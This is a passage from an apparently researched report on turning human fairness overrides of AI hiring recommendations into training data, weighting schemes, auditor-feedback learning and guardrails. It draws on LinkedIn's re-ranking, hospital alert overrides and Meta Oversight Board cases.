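Invented CVs can contain other shortcuts. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited a tool that suggests the order in which hiring committees on a Dutch academic job platform should read CVs. They tested it on 300 invented CVs at four levels of quality, and found that sorting by length alone put the 75 best at the top. When they generated a new set with a common length budget, counting mentions of the publication venues named in the job advertisement separated the quality levels almost perfectly.

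The test for B has a similar weakness. Filling a 14-month gap adds text, so a higher score may be due to the CV's length. Testers can check this by adding the same amount of text elsewhere in the CV. They should also withhold some tests from the engineers, who may otherwise adjust the model to pass the known cases while it still fails on similar new ones.

### Weighting cases by their chance of review

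In 1952, survey statisticians worked out how to correct for unequal chances of selection: they weighted each case by the inverse of its selection probability. The record for A and B gives a review probability of 0.05, so engineers multiply the case's loss by 1/0.05 = 20 in training.

Suppose a platform produces 10,000 slates. Reviewers check all 1,000 borderline slates and a random 5% of the other 9,000, which is 450. They find 100 unfair slates in the first group and nine in the second. Without weights, the unfair share appears to be 109 out of 1,450, or 7.5%. If each randomly sampled slate is weighted to count as 20, the estimated total is 100 + (9 × 20) = 280 out of 10,000, or 2.8%.

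The weighted estimate is right on average but less stable. Three more unfair slates in the small sample would have added 60 to the total, and the 95% range is roughly 165 to 395 unfair slates. By a standard approximation, the 1,450 weighted cases give about as much information as 550 equally weighted ones. With a review probability of 0.001, a single case would count 1,000 times, and one careless override could visibly change the model. Engineers often cap the weights for this reason. A cap of ten would make the estimate more stable but lower it to 190, which is too low.

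The recorded probability also covers only part of the selection. The platform chose vacancy 318 at random, but R-07 then chose to look at fourteenth place rather than the three places above it. A weight of 20 corrects only for the platform's choice.

Weighting can't help people who had no chance of review. If an early filter removes everyone with a long career break, the log contains no such applicants, and giving the other cases 20 times the weight won't add any. The same is true when software picks cases by a fixed rule. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated a common rule that always sends the reviewer the CV with the least certain prediction. Half of the 300 CVs were relevant to the job, but only 22 of the first 120 labelled were. At each step the rule selected one CV with probability 1 and all the others with probability 0, so the selection probabilities couldn't be used to correct the sample.

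The remedy is to give everyone some chance of being selected for review before the review starts. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a hiring prototype that shows recruiters a second list of candidates it is uncertain about and lets them decide how many to see. This reaches people whom an ordinary ranking would hide, but not those whom the model confidently and wrongly rejects. A small random sample from the whole pool would give them a chance too. Because the probability that someone appeals is unknown, appeals are better used as tests than in a weighted estimate.

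### Marking what happens after an override

After R-07's swap, the employer interviewed B. The platform records that interview in its ordinary data, along with every click, reply and hire. Unless someone marks it, engineers will later read it as the result of model 3.2's slate, although the model had left B out.

This causes two errors. First, an evaluation would credit the model with an interview that the model would have prevented. Second, engineers who correct for exposure usually divide each outcome by the probability that the model would show the candidate. If the model would never have put B on the slate, that probability is zero and the calculation fails. If they instead use the usual probability for tenth place, they treat R-07's choice as the model's.

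The training data should therefore record that a reviewer placed B on the slate. The other nine applicants' records need the same note, because those applicants competed with B instead of A. Engineers don't need to delete the outcomes. B's interview is rare evidence about someone the model would have left off the slate, and it is useful as long as engineers know it came from an override.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, notes that clicks are frequent but weak signals, while hires are rare and come late. An unmarked hire may therefore affect training far more than an unmarked click, especially if engineers give hires extra weight.

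### How much should a few overrides count?

Overrides are rare even where people review many recommendations. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) describes a live recruiting service where recruiters could correct the software's assessment of each candidate. Recruiters reviewed 873 candidates, opened the correction form for 144, and filled in at least one value for 120. They entered 927 values in total, 39 of which differed from the output of the model in use. The recruiters had seen the model's prediction first, so automation bias may have made them agree with it more often. These were corrections to individual features of a match, so fairness overrides are probably even rarer.

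If a platform had a million ordinary interactions and 500 fairness overrides, the overrides would make up 0.05% of the training data and have almost no effect. For the overrides to carry 10% of the total weight, each would have to count as much as 222 ordinary interactions. Taka and colleagues gave feedback and existing data equal total weight, which here would make each override count as much as 2,000 interactions.

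Large weights magnify mistakes. If 25 of the 500 overrides are wrong, a weight of 2,000 makes them as influential as 50,000 false interactions. If R-07 made 100 of the overrides, one person's judgements would account for 10% of the total training weight. The model may also memorise the 500 cases and become worse at predicting what everyone else wants. Engineers can check for this by trying several weights and testing each version on overrides and ordinary interactions kept out of training. Capping each reviewer's total weight would limit any one person's influence.

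A small separate model needs far fewer examples. The tool that Mohammadi and colleagues audited keeps its large language component fixed and trains a simple model on top for each committee. Training starts once the committee has marked three CVs as relevant and three as irrelevant, and the model retrains after every further label. On synthetic CVs with the same length limit, 24 labels were enough to produce a nearly ideal reading order. The tool discards the model when the session ends, so neither the committee's mistakes nor its corrections carry over to the next vacancy.

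## Can a system learn fairness from flagged pairs of people?

R-07 could see that A and B deserved similar treatment, but could hardly have written a formula for how similar any two applicants are, which individual fairness normally requires. Since 2018, researchers have studied mathematically whether a system can do without such a formula if someone keeps pointing out similar people whom it treated too differently. This work began with *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018), which describes a hypothetical regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't state the rule.

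These works call the reviewer an auditor, who never edits a slate and only files audit flags, each naming two people. The later papers prove that a system can learn from such flags, so that violations make up a shrinking share of its decisions. But it may learn very slowly, and the proofs rely on conditions that few recommenders could meet.

### What counts as a violation

The later papers say that a system has treated two people unfairly if

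π(x) − π(x′) > d(x, x′) + α

- x and x′ are the records of two people, and x is the one the system favoured.
- π(x) is the probability that the system selects x. The rule that produces these probabilities is called the policy.
- d(x, x′) is how different the auditor considers the two people, from 0 to 1. The auditor never has to state this number.
- α is the tolerance, an extra gap that the auditor lets pass.

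Suppose the system selects A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.45. An auditor who thinks career breaks are irrelevant might put the distance between them at 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.10, the limit is 0.15, so the gap of 0.25 is a violation. An auditor who thinks the break matters might put the distance at 0.20, which raises the limit to 0.30, so this auditor would not object. The first auditor's flag shows that the gap was too wide, but not by how much.

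The definition fits poorly with a recommender that always shows the ten highest-scoring candidates. If A is in the top ten and B is not, the system selects A with probability 1 and B with probability 0, which violates the definition unless the auditor considers them almost completely different. A platform would have to vary its recommendations at random to narrow the gap, which is easier for a shop than for an employer filling one vacancy.

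### How a flag changes the system

Learning proceeds in rounds. In each round, k people arrive, such as the applicants for one vacancy, and the system goes through four steps:

1. It predicts who is suitable, giving each person a probability of selection.
2. The auditor flags a pair or reports no violation.
3. If there is a flag, the system adds a penalty that grows with the gap between the two people.
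4. It updates its policy using the outcomes and penalties from all the rounds so far.

Gillen and colleagues needed strong assumptions to make this work. Their auditor must report every violating pair in each round, and the auditor's distances must follow a Mahalanobis formula, a kind of straight-line distance that gives fixed weights to features and combinations of features. A reviewer who ignores career breaks of up to two years but objects to longer ones would not fit this formula if the data recorded only each break's length.

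Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, first released in 2020, dropped both requirements. Their auditor reports only one violating pair per round, and the distances can follow any pattern and even change between rounds. The system turns the flag into ordinary training data by adding C copies of A labelled "unsuitable" and C copies of B labelled "suitable". The expected number of errors on these copies is

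C × π(A) + C × (1 − π(B)) = C + C × (π(A) − π(B))

so reducing errors also reduces the gap. The number of copies has to be large enough that a violation costs more than the system could gain by predicting everyone's outcome correctly. For ten people and a safety margin of 0.1, the proof requires at least 110 copies of each person, or 220 artificial examples beside ten real ones. Closing the gap between A and B would then cut the expected errors on the copies from 137.5 to 110.

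As in ordinary pairwise training, the penalty lowers A's chances and can put B ahead of A. But here, if that happens in a later round, the auditor can flag the pair in the opposite direction.

With a fixed penalty, a system can also keep violating fairness if it predicts outcomes unusually well in some rounds, because those gains can offset its penalties in others. Bechavod and colleagues originally missed this in one proof. Their 2022 revision corrects the error and adds the assumption that, in rounds without violations, the system makes at least as many errors as the best fair policy.

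Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, removes the need for that assumption by letting the size of the penalty change. The system minimises

average prediction error + λ × penalty for the flagged pair

The weight λ starts at zero, rises after each flag and falls slightly when there is none. With a planned 10,000 rounds and a tolerance of 0.1, the settings in the proof add roughly 0.0005 per flag, so a single flag would not fix B's ranking. After 1,000 flags in a row, λ would reach only about 0.5, and closing a gap of 0.25 would then count about as much as getting one more of the ten predictions right.

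### Learning only from the people selected

The procedure so far assumes that the system eventually receives data on who was suitable, including among the people it rejected. Employers don't get this data for applicants they reject. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) therefore studies systems that receive outcomes only for the people they select.

Their solution is to change the penalties. Selecting a suitable person has a penalty of 0, selecting an unsuitable person has a penalty of 1, and rejecting anyone has a penalty of ½. The penalty for rejection doesn't depend on the missing outcome, so the system can always calculate it. The right decision still has a lower penalty than the wrong one, whether or not the person is suitable. The gap is half as large as before in both cases, so the best policy stays the same.

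This is closer to hiring but still optimistic, since most of the candidates whom Jobindex's recruiters contacted never replied.

### Combining several auditors

Bechavod and Roth also replace the single auditor with a panel whose members may disagree. A pair counts as a violation if a chosen share of the panel objects, anywhere from one member to all of them. The platform can try different shares on the same flags without more work from the auditors.

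Suppose three auditors compare A and B. The first objects to any gap above 0.10, the second to any gap above 0.20 and the third to any gap above 0.35. The table shows when the gap would count as a violation under each of four possible rules.

| Rule | Gap of 0.15 | Gap of 0.25 | Gap of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one objects | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| At least two object | None | Violation | Violation |
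| All three object | None | None | Violation |
| Exactly one objects | Violation | None | None |

The last rule is perverse, because the system could escape a violation by treating A and B even more differently. Bechavod excludes such rules by requiring every rule to be monotone, meaning that an extra objection can never turn a violation into a non-violation. Many rules besides majority voting meet this requirement. One of Bechavod's examples has five auditors and finds a violation if a particular auditor objects or if any four do.

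Monotone rules also simplify the mathematics. If a lenient auditor objects to a gap, every stricter auditor objects too, so five auditors can produce only six patterns of objections to a given pair, instead of 32. As the gap widens, a monotone rule switches from "none" to "violation" at most once, at one auditor's limit. In the table, the rule that at least two must object always gives the same result as the second auditor's judgment. The system can therefore learn from the panel as if from one person, although that person may differ from pair to pair.

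A panel creates more work for its members. An auditor whose objection is enough by itself needs to report only one pair, but panel members each have to list every pair they object to. If each reported only one, they might all choose different pairs and miss the one most of them object to. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 200 applicants form 19,900. If an auditor spent as long on each pair as R-07 spent on the swap, checking every pair would take five hours for the ten people and about 2,200 hours for the 200 applicants.

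### What the bounds guarantee

The proofs limit two quantities. One is the number of rounds that contain a violation. The other is regret:

regret = the system's errors − the errors of the best fixed policy that is fair in every round

If the best fair policy made 20,000 errors and the system made 20,100, the regret would be 100. Bechavod's limits grow with the number of rounds, T, as shown below. The figures for 10,000 rounds leave out all constants.

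| Outcomes the system sees | Regret | For T = 10,000 | Rounds with a violation | For T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | √T | 100 | T^(3/4) | 1,000 |
| Only those of people selected | T^(2/3) | 464 | T^(5/6) | 2,154 |

A platform can trade one quantity for the other. When it sees everyone's outcomes, it can limit both to T^(2/3), or about 464 when T is 10,000. Bechavod gives T^(7/9), about 1,292, as the best earlier limit on both for a comparable algorithm. When the platform sees only selected people's outcomes, the new limit is T^(7/9), down from T^(41/45), or about 4,410. The new limits appear to be the best so far for this kind of auditor, but nobody has established how much lower they could go.

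Both quantities grow more slowly than T, so their share of all rounds shrinks. If violations exactly match the T^(3/4) limit, they occur in 10% of 10,000 rounds and 1% of 100 million. The auditor in Gillen and colleagues' work gives more information, so the limit on violations grows much more slowly. It roughly doubles between 10,000 and 100 million rounds, while T^(3/4) rises a thousandfold.

Bechavod's limit on violations also grows with the number of people per round and with 1/α. For ten people and a tolerance of 0.1, these factors multiply it by about 560. The limit is then about 560,000 violations in 10,000 rounds, which is too high to rule anything out. It falls below one violation per round only after about 100 billion rounds, and even this estimate leaves out other constants. Actual systems might do much better, since the limit describes the worst case.

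The method also takes a lot of computation. In each round, the system estimates its selection probabilities by training many models on past data with random noise added. For ten people, 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence, the proof's settings require about 97,000 models per round. Bechavod calls the method efficient because this number hardly grows with the number of rounds.

The guarantees are valuable mainly because they assume little about the applicants. They hold even if an adversary chooses who arrives in each round. If applicants come at random from a stable population, Bechavod and colleagues also prove a bound for new people, under their added assumption. After 10,000 rounds, a policy that averages all the earlier policies would exceed the auditor's limit by more than about 0.1 for at most about 10% of random pairs, again ignoring constant factors.

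None of this guarantees fair treatment for B. The limits apply to the number of rounds with a violation, so a slate with 45 unfair pairs counts the same as a slate with one. They don't require the remaining violations to fall evenly on men and women. They also cover only comparisons within a round, so the system could treat B worse than a similar applicant for another vacancy. Gillen and colleagues restricted comparisons to a single round partly so that a system could improve without having to repeat its early mistakes. They also note that no system can keep both regret and violations low if the comparisons extend across rounds.

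### Real auditors and long slates

The auditor must report a violation whenever one exists, but people often miss them, as the FairAware test showed. Bechavod's procedure treats silence as approval and slightly lowers the penalty for unfairness, even when the auditor has missed a violation.

Auditors must also see everyone in the round, because an auditor who sees only the ten people on the slate can't flag A and B. If the auditor sees all 200 applicants, the part of the limit that depends on the number of people rises from about 56 to more than 10,000. A platform that audits only 5% of its slates also fails to meet the theorem's assumption that there is an auditor in every round.

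The theory allows auditors to disagree with each other, and it allows new auditors with different standards to take over in the next round. But it requires that an auditor who objects to a gap between two people also object to any wider gap between them, and a tired reviewer might not.

Inconsistent standards also make the regret guarantee less useful. The comparison policy must satisfy every panel in every round, with no tolerance in Bechavod's main theorem. The more often some panel is very strict, the fewer policies qualify. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance always qualifies, because the auditor can object only to differences in treatment. If auditors are strict enough, the guarantee may only require the system to predict about as well as that lottery.

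Finally, the classification model used in the later papers doesn't limit how many people can be selected. It can raise B's chance of selection without lowering anyone else's, whereas adding B to a full slate of ten means removing someone else.

*Beyond Binary* (2026) instead assumes that a separate monitoring step gives the system a numerical loss for each criterion, including fairness. That makes learning easier, but someone then has to measure unfairness, which the flags were supposed to make unnecessary.

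### Asking people in advance

A platform can avoid live auditing by collecting judgements before it trains the system. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, show stakeholders a set of pairs and offer four answers. For A and B, these would be:

- the system must treat A and B the same;
- it must treat A at least as well as B;
- it must treat B at least as well as A;
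- it may treat them differently.

The system then looks for the most accurate policy that respects the answers. Since people may contradict one another, the method allows two kinds of slack. The first permits a small gap for every pair. The second lets pairs exceed that gap, as long as the average excess over all pairs stays under a limit, with more weight given to demands that more people share. If the permitted gap is 0.10, the gap of 0.25 between A and B exceeds it by 0.15. If 60% of stakeholders want B treated at least as well as A, this pair adds 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 to the total before averaging.

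The researchers tried this with 43 undergraduates and COMPAS records of criminal defendants in Florida. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said which pairs the system should treat equally when predicting reoffending. Together, the students produced 1,432 constraints.

The effect on accuracy varied widely. For some students, fairness improved greatly with little loss of accuracy, while for others the system could do no better than mix its most accurate model with random guesses. The number of constraints explained only part of this variation, since error rates differed by nearly eight percentage points among students who had each chosen about 16 constraints. The researchers estimate that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all of the conflict with accuracy. In a company, those would be the cases to discuss first.

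The students were not defendants or court staff, so their answers are weak evidence of what the people affected would want. The researchers also measured accuracy on the same data they used for training.

Some pairs of people are too different to compare directly. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) proposes ranking such people within their own groups and treating those at the same level as similar. The top tenth of applicants with career breaks would then count as similar to the top tenth of those without. The method assumes that the two groups deserve equal results, whatever their qualifications. An American employer that used it to rank women and men separately would also risk breaking the ban on adjusting test scores by sex.

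Other researchers use people's answers to estimate the distance formula. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) found that several methods predicted people's ratings about equally well but differed in how well they matched new comparisons. It left open how much the raters' inconsistency contributed.

### How wide a gap is acceptable?

Knowing that two people are similar doesn't tell us how close their scores should be. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asks the two questions separately, again with COMPAS data. Ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

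Another 60 people gave 12,000 judgements on whether gaps in risk scores were acceptable for similar defendants. Each person's limit was the gap they would accept half the time. The median limit was 0.039 in a panel of Black respondents and 0.063 in a panel of white respondents, though the results don't clearly establish a difference between the panels. Both are well below the tolerance of 0.10 in the example above. If a platform halved that tolerance to 0.05, Bechavod's bound on violations would double and the number of models per round would quadruple.

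Shah also found an easy way to meet a limit without helping anyone. Moving every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5 reduced the share of pairs in violation from 22% to zero. Each person stayed on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off, so every decision stayed the same and accuracy remained at 68%, but the scores became less informative. A job platform could likewise move the scores of A and B closer together and still leave B in fourteenth place. This trick fails if auditors judge people's actual chances of selection instead of their scores, so a platform should test its fairness standard on the slate.

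Standards can also change after launch, and Shah calculates how far scores must then move. Suppose four applicants score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the existing standard allows neighbours to differ by at most 1/3. A new standard requires the first two, and the last two, to be within 1/6 of each other. The platform can meet it by moving each score by 1/12. If it must also keep to the old standard, it has to move some scores by 1/6. If it doesn't yet know whether the new limit will apply to those pairs or to the middle pair, it has to move some scores by 1/4 to satisfy both possibilities, three times as far as either new standard alone would require. With more applicants, this uncertainty can force much larger extra changes, so a company has a practical reason to settle its policy on career breaks before it adjusts anyone's score.

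## How do repeated overrides become rules that limit the recommender?

Once a company has settled its policy on career breaks, engineers can write it as a guardrail instead of waiting for a model to learn it. The guardrail applies to every slate after they switch it on. A mistaken guardrail affects just as many slates, so a company should want more evidence for a rule than R-07 needed for one swap.

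### Finding a pattern

Suppose reviewers check 2,000 slates in six months and make 60 fairness overrides. An analyst groups the overrides by reason code, by the standard the reviewer named and by how the two applicants differed. In 24 overrides, the reviewer promoted someone with a career break over someone without one.

Hospitals have more experience of this kind of search. Their software interrupts doctors and nurses with alerts, and staff can override an alert and type a comment explaining why. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) studied these comments at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. Of the 282 alert rules in use, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments per rule and checked them against patients' records and the rule's logic. They found that 62 of the 120 rules had fired at least once when, by their own logic, they shouldn't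 have. Another 13 didn't account for something important in the patient's record.

The researchers also tried three quick ways to find these 75 faulty rules. Each ranked all 120 rules. A random order would have put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20.

| Rules ranked by | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with frustrated wording | 16 |
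| Share of comments that a trained classifier picked out | 17 |

The number of comments was therefore a poor guide, but a simple list of angry words and punctuation worked almost as well as the classifier. The hospital group now emails each day's comments, with the angry ones highlighted, to the team that maintains the alerts.

Some overrides aren't objections to the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in kidney patients, and the reason they chose most often was that they would measure the pressure again. Comments help only if people write meaningful ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals typed a reason for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and that 68% of those entries were meaningless strings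 such as "CCCC".

The hospital researchers could tell when an alert rule had misfired because its logic was written down. The analyst is working with a learned model that has no written logic, so 24 similar overrides show that reviewers disagree with the model, but the analyst still has to find out why.

### Finding the cause

The analyst can rescore each of the 24 promoted applicants with the career gap filled in. Suppose 18 would then have reached the top ten without an override. The penalty for career breaks explains those 18 cases, but something else held back the other six, so a rule about breaks would not help them.

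Comments sometimes make the cause of an error easy to find. One Boston alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one. A doctor had typed "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", and the software had filed carvedilol, a beta blocker, under a drug class that the rule didn't check.

In other cases the software is working as designed. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked at about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system, and found that eleven accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the eleven had steady numbers, and four of those eight existed to satisfy regulations, so the hospital could not simply drop them.

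Another of the eleven alerts warned that a patient was not in the right isolation for an infection. Overrides of this alert jumped in April 2023, although technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Through interviews, Al Wahsh and colleagues found two reasons for the jump. The hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time, and the alert, designed for infection-control staff, was also interrupting bedside nurses, who felt that the task was outside their job. They recommended sending the alert silently to infection-control staff only. On a job platform, overrides could likewise jump after hiring policy changes or new reviewers arrive, even if the model stays the same.

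### Drafting the rule and replaying old slates

A draft rule needs a condition and an action that software can apply without interpretation. "Treat career breaks fairly" is too vague for this, but software can apply "Score applicants as if they had no career break of up to 24 months, without counting the time as experience." To write the second version, the company has to decide how long a break the rule covers and whether to credit B with 14 months of experience.

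Engineers can then apply the draft rule to the 2,000 logged slates. Suppose it changes 140 of them, including the 18 that reviewers had corrected for this reason. On the other 122, either the reviewers missed a problem or the rule goes too far. The company can show reviewers both versions of a sample of these slates, without saying which is which. It should also examine who would lose a place, since at least 140 applicants would.

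A replay shows who would have appeared but not how employers would have responded, so the company has to measure again after launch. One Boston alert meant to warn of low potassium also fired when the laboratory had entered text instead of a number. Correcting it cut the alerts from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule triggered alerts for blood tests in patients who used the drug cyclosporine only as eye drops. The team excluded eye drops, which was medically right, but the number of alerts did not fall significantly. Forecasts also need to be checked against results after launch. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* proposes 14 strategies for refining alerts, advises switching off four alerts, and estimates that this would end 32% of irrelevant alerts.

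A rule still needs an owner after it goes live. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that the Mayo Clinic followed up on new alerts soon after launch, but that responsibility for them was often unclear later. For the career-break rule, the company could record an owner, the 18 cases that justify it and an expiry date, say 12 months ahead. Shortly before that date, the owner would replay recent slates and decide whether to renew the rule. Without this review, the rule could expire unnoticed and the old penalty would return.

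### Five kinds of rule

The same 18 cases could lead to any of these rules:

| Kind of rule | Version for career breaks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum representation | If 15% of applicants have had a break, at least one must be in the top ten | The one chosen may not be B |
| Eligibility filter | No early filter may exclude people because of a break | They may still rank too low to appear |
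| Blocked feature | The model may not use breaks in scores | The model may infer a break from employment dates |
| Routing to human review | A reviewer sees any slate where filling a gap would bring someone into the top ten | It uses reviewers' time |
| Release test | Nobody may launch a model if filling a gap changes test scores by more than 0.1 | It doesn't change slates from the current model |

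An eligibility filter decides who can appear at all, so it can also cause unfairness. If an employer's filter removes everyone currently out of work, people on a career break never reach the scoring model, and none of the other four rules can bring them back.

Routing slates to reviewers suits cases where the company can't yet state the right answer. In the replay, it would have sent them 140 slates, or almost 16 hours of work at R-07's pace. Blocking the feature takes no reviewer time, but it treats every break alike, including those an employer might have good reason to consider, such as a surgeon's five years away from operating.

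### A minimum share of each slate

Minimum representation has the longest public record, largely because of LinkedIn, the professional network. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a rule that LinkedIn added to its search tool for recruiters. For a group with target share p, the number of its members in the top k places must satisfy

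p × k, rounded down ≤ members in the top k ≤ p × k, rounded up

In the example, 80 of the 200 applicants are women, so p is 0.4. The rule requires at least 2 women in the top 5 and at least 4 in the top 10. These minimums are also the maximums because 0.4 × 5 and 0.4 × 10 are whole numbers.

The method LinkedIn launched fills the slate one place at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the software takes that group's highest-scoring remaining member. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring remaining person from any group still below its maximum. The table uses invented scores for the first nine places and assumes everyone from tenth to thirteenth place is a man.

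| Place | Model's order | Women required so far | Order under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 3.4 | 0 | Man, 3.4 |
| 2 | Man, 3.2 | 0 | Man, 3.2 |
| 3 | Man, 3.1 | 1 | Woman, 2.9 |
| 4 | Woman, 2.9 | 1 | Man, 3.1 |
| 5 | Man, 2.8 | 2 | Woman, 2.6 |
| 6 | Woman, 2.6 | 2 | Man, 2.8 |
| 7 | Man, 2.5 | 2 | Man, 2.5 |
| 8 | Woman, 2.4 | 3 | Woman, 2.4 |
| 9 | Man, 2.2 | 3 | Man, 2.2 |
| 10 | A, man, 2.0 | 4 | B, woman, 1.4 |

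The rule makes the same swap as R-07, but only because B is the next woman on the list. If the applicant in eleventh place were a woman, she would get the place and B would still be left out. The rule would not help a man with a career break. An employer using such a rule on its own applicants would also face legal limits on preferring people by sex.

Each woman in the table enters at the last place the rule allows, because men outscore her until then. Since the minimum is rounded down, a short slate may not guarantee a small group any places. In the top ten, this happens to any group that makes up less than 10% of the applicants.

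### What LinkedIn found

LinkedIn set the target separately for each search, using the gender split among everyone who matched the recruiter's criteria. In a three-week test in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, it showed re-ranked results to a random half of the tool's users.

| Measure | Model's order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum at every place | 33% | 95% |
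| Average skew of the worse-off gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's share of the results divided by its target share, so zero means an exact match. The example slate has three women among ten and a target of 40%, so its skew for women is ln(0.3/0.4), or −0.288, which is close to LinkedIn's starting average.

The number of messages recruiters sent did not change significantly, and neither did the number candidates accepted, which suggests that recruiters found the new lists as useful as the old ones. This result is more informative than the fairness gains, which are unsurprising because both fairness figures measure what the rule enforces. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all users of the tool. The reported results do not show who got hired. The target also depends on the search criteria, so if a criterion wrongly excludes women, the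 target for women falls too.

Less is known about the rule's later use. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, an audit by Behzad, Devic and colleagues, collected results for about 26,000 candidates between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers inferred gender mainly from first names and used a cheaper version of the tool, which shows only people within three steps of the user in LinkedIn's contact network.

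Behzad and colleagues found that women were under-represented in the first 25 places in nearly every search for which they had an almost complete list of results. The gap had mostly closed by about the hundredth place, and they take this pattern as a sign that LinkedIn still adjusts its rankings by gender. The narrowing is weak evidence, because six of their eight most complete lists had fewer than 200 people. The top 100 is more than half of such a list, so it will resemble the whole list under almost any ranking.

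The shortage of women at the top doesn't prove that LinkedIn dropped the rule either, because the rule can leave women almost one person short at any point in the ranking, as in the worked example. Near the top, that is a large gap. But the researchers also found a skew significantly worse than −0.011 across the first 100 places, where being one person short makes little difference.

A rule for single slates can't control gaps that appear across repeated searches. In one study that repeated a search on later days, women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 more often than men, by about seven percentage points.

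### Rule or retraining?

LinkedIn's engineers chose a re-ranking rule over changing the training data or the model because the rule works with any model and they could build it as a separate component. Other software also edits the list after the model has scored it, for example by removing candidates who already work for the recruiter's company. Those edits could undo a fairness correction made inside the model, so the engineers applied theirs last.

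| | Rule | Retraining on overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often days, once the company agrees on the wording | Usually longer, since engineers need enough cases and must test a new model |
| Reach | Only cases that meet the written condition | Also similar cases that nobody listed |
| Legibility | Staff can read it and argue about it | Engineers must infer from tests what changed |
| Side effects | Sharp cut-offs and conflicts with other rules | Changes to the scores of unrelated applicants |

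The career-break rule has such a cut-off. It protects an applicant with a 24-month break but not one with a 25-month break. A retrained model might treat the two applicants alike, but it might do so by penalising both.

A company can apply a rule immediately and retrain the model later. Geyik and colleagues describe their re-ranker as a "fail-safe" that complements work on the model. Whether a rule is compatible with retraining depends on how it is worded. If the rule adds 0.6 to the score of everyone with a break, and retraining then removes the penalty for breaks, B ends up 0.6 ahead of A. A rule that scores people as if they had no break does no harm after retraining, and its owner can retire it once replays show that it no longer changes any slates.

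### A cartoon that stayed on the wrong list

Two cases at Meta show what can happen after a rule goes live. Both concern moderation (whether a post may stay up) rather than ranking. Meta can restore a post without removing another, whereas adding B to a full slate means removing someone else. The cases are still useful evidence about how appeals reach the people who maintain a rule.

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person lying on the ground. The cartoon broke no Facebook rule, but a human reviewer mistakenly added it to a "bank" of material linked to criminal organisations. Software compares posts with the images in such a bank and can remove matches automatically. Two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image is added to this type of bank.

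The software removed the Colombian post in January 2022, 16 months after it went up. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal on a different ground, incitement to violence. Other people who had posted the same cartoon also had it removed. In all, 215 people appealed and 210 of them won. Each successful appeal restored one post, but the image stayed in the bank and continued to trigger removals.

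According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta's systems detected the pattern of successful appeals and alerted engineers around the time the post was removed, but a month later nobody had reviewed the image. The Board is an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Meta restored the post, reversed the remaining removals and cancelled the associated penalties only after the Board took up the case. It did not let the Board publish the total number of removals.

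The Oversight Board recommended that Meta

- review a banked image whenever many people appeal and a high share of them win;
- set a time limit between that trigger and the removal of a harmless image from the bank;
- publish error rates for each content policy.

Meta accepted the first recommendation in part in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a reply it last updated in June 2023. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching items until someone has reviewed them. It described the threshold only as a small number of successful appeals and a reasonable ratio of successes to failures. On the second recommendation, Meta said that time limits would continue to vary between banks, although some teams already pulled heavily appealed items for possible review within 48 hours. It declined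 to publish error rates in the form the Board wanted, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system would mislead.

A circuit breaker addresses the failure better than another alert would, because it stops the removals even if nobody reads the alerts. If the 215 appeals arrived in random order, a breaker set to trip when nine of the first ten succeeded would have had about a 98% chance of tripping at the tenth appeal.

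A job platform would need a signal other than appeals, since applicants who never appear on a slate rarely know that they could appeal. It could count how often reviewers reverse the effect of each guardrail, if the override log records which rule moved which applicant. This evidence would be less clear than in the cartoon case, because applicants affected by the same rule differ from each other. Every copy of the cartoon was the same image, so a few successful appeals were good evidence about the rest.

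### Breast cancer posts and human review

The second case led to a routing rule. Meta's software had removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms for nudity, although Meta's policy allowed nudity that raised awareness of the disease. In January 2021, the Board recommended better detection of text within images so that the software would recognise such posts, and Meta launched improvements that July. When the software now detects signs of a breast cancer context, it can send the post to a person for review instead of removing it.

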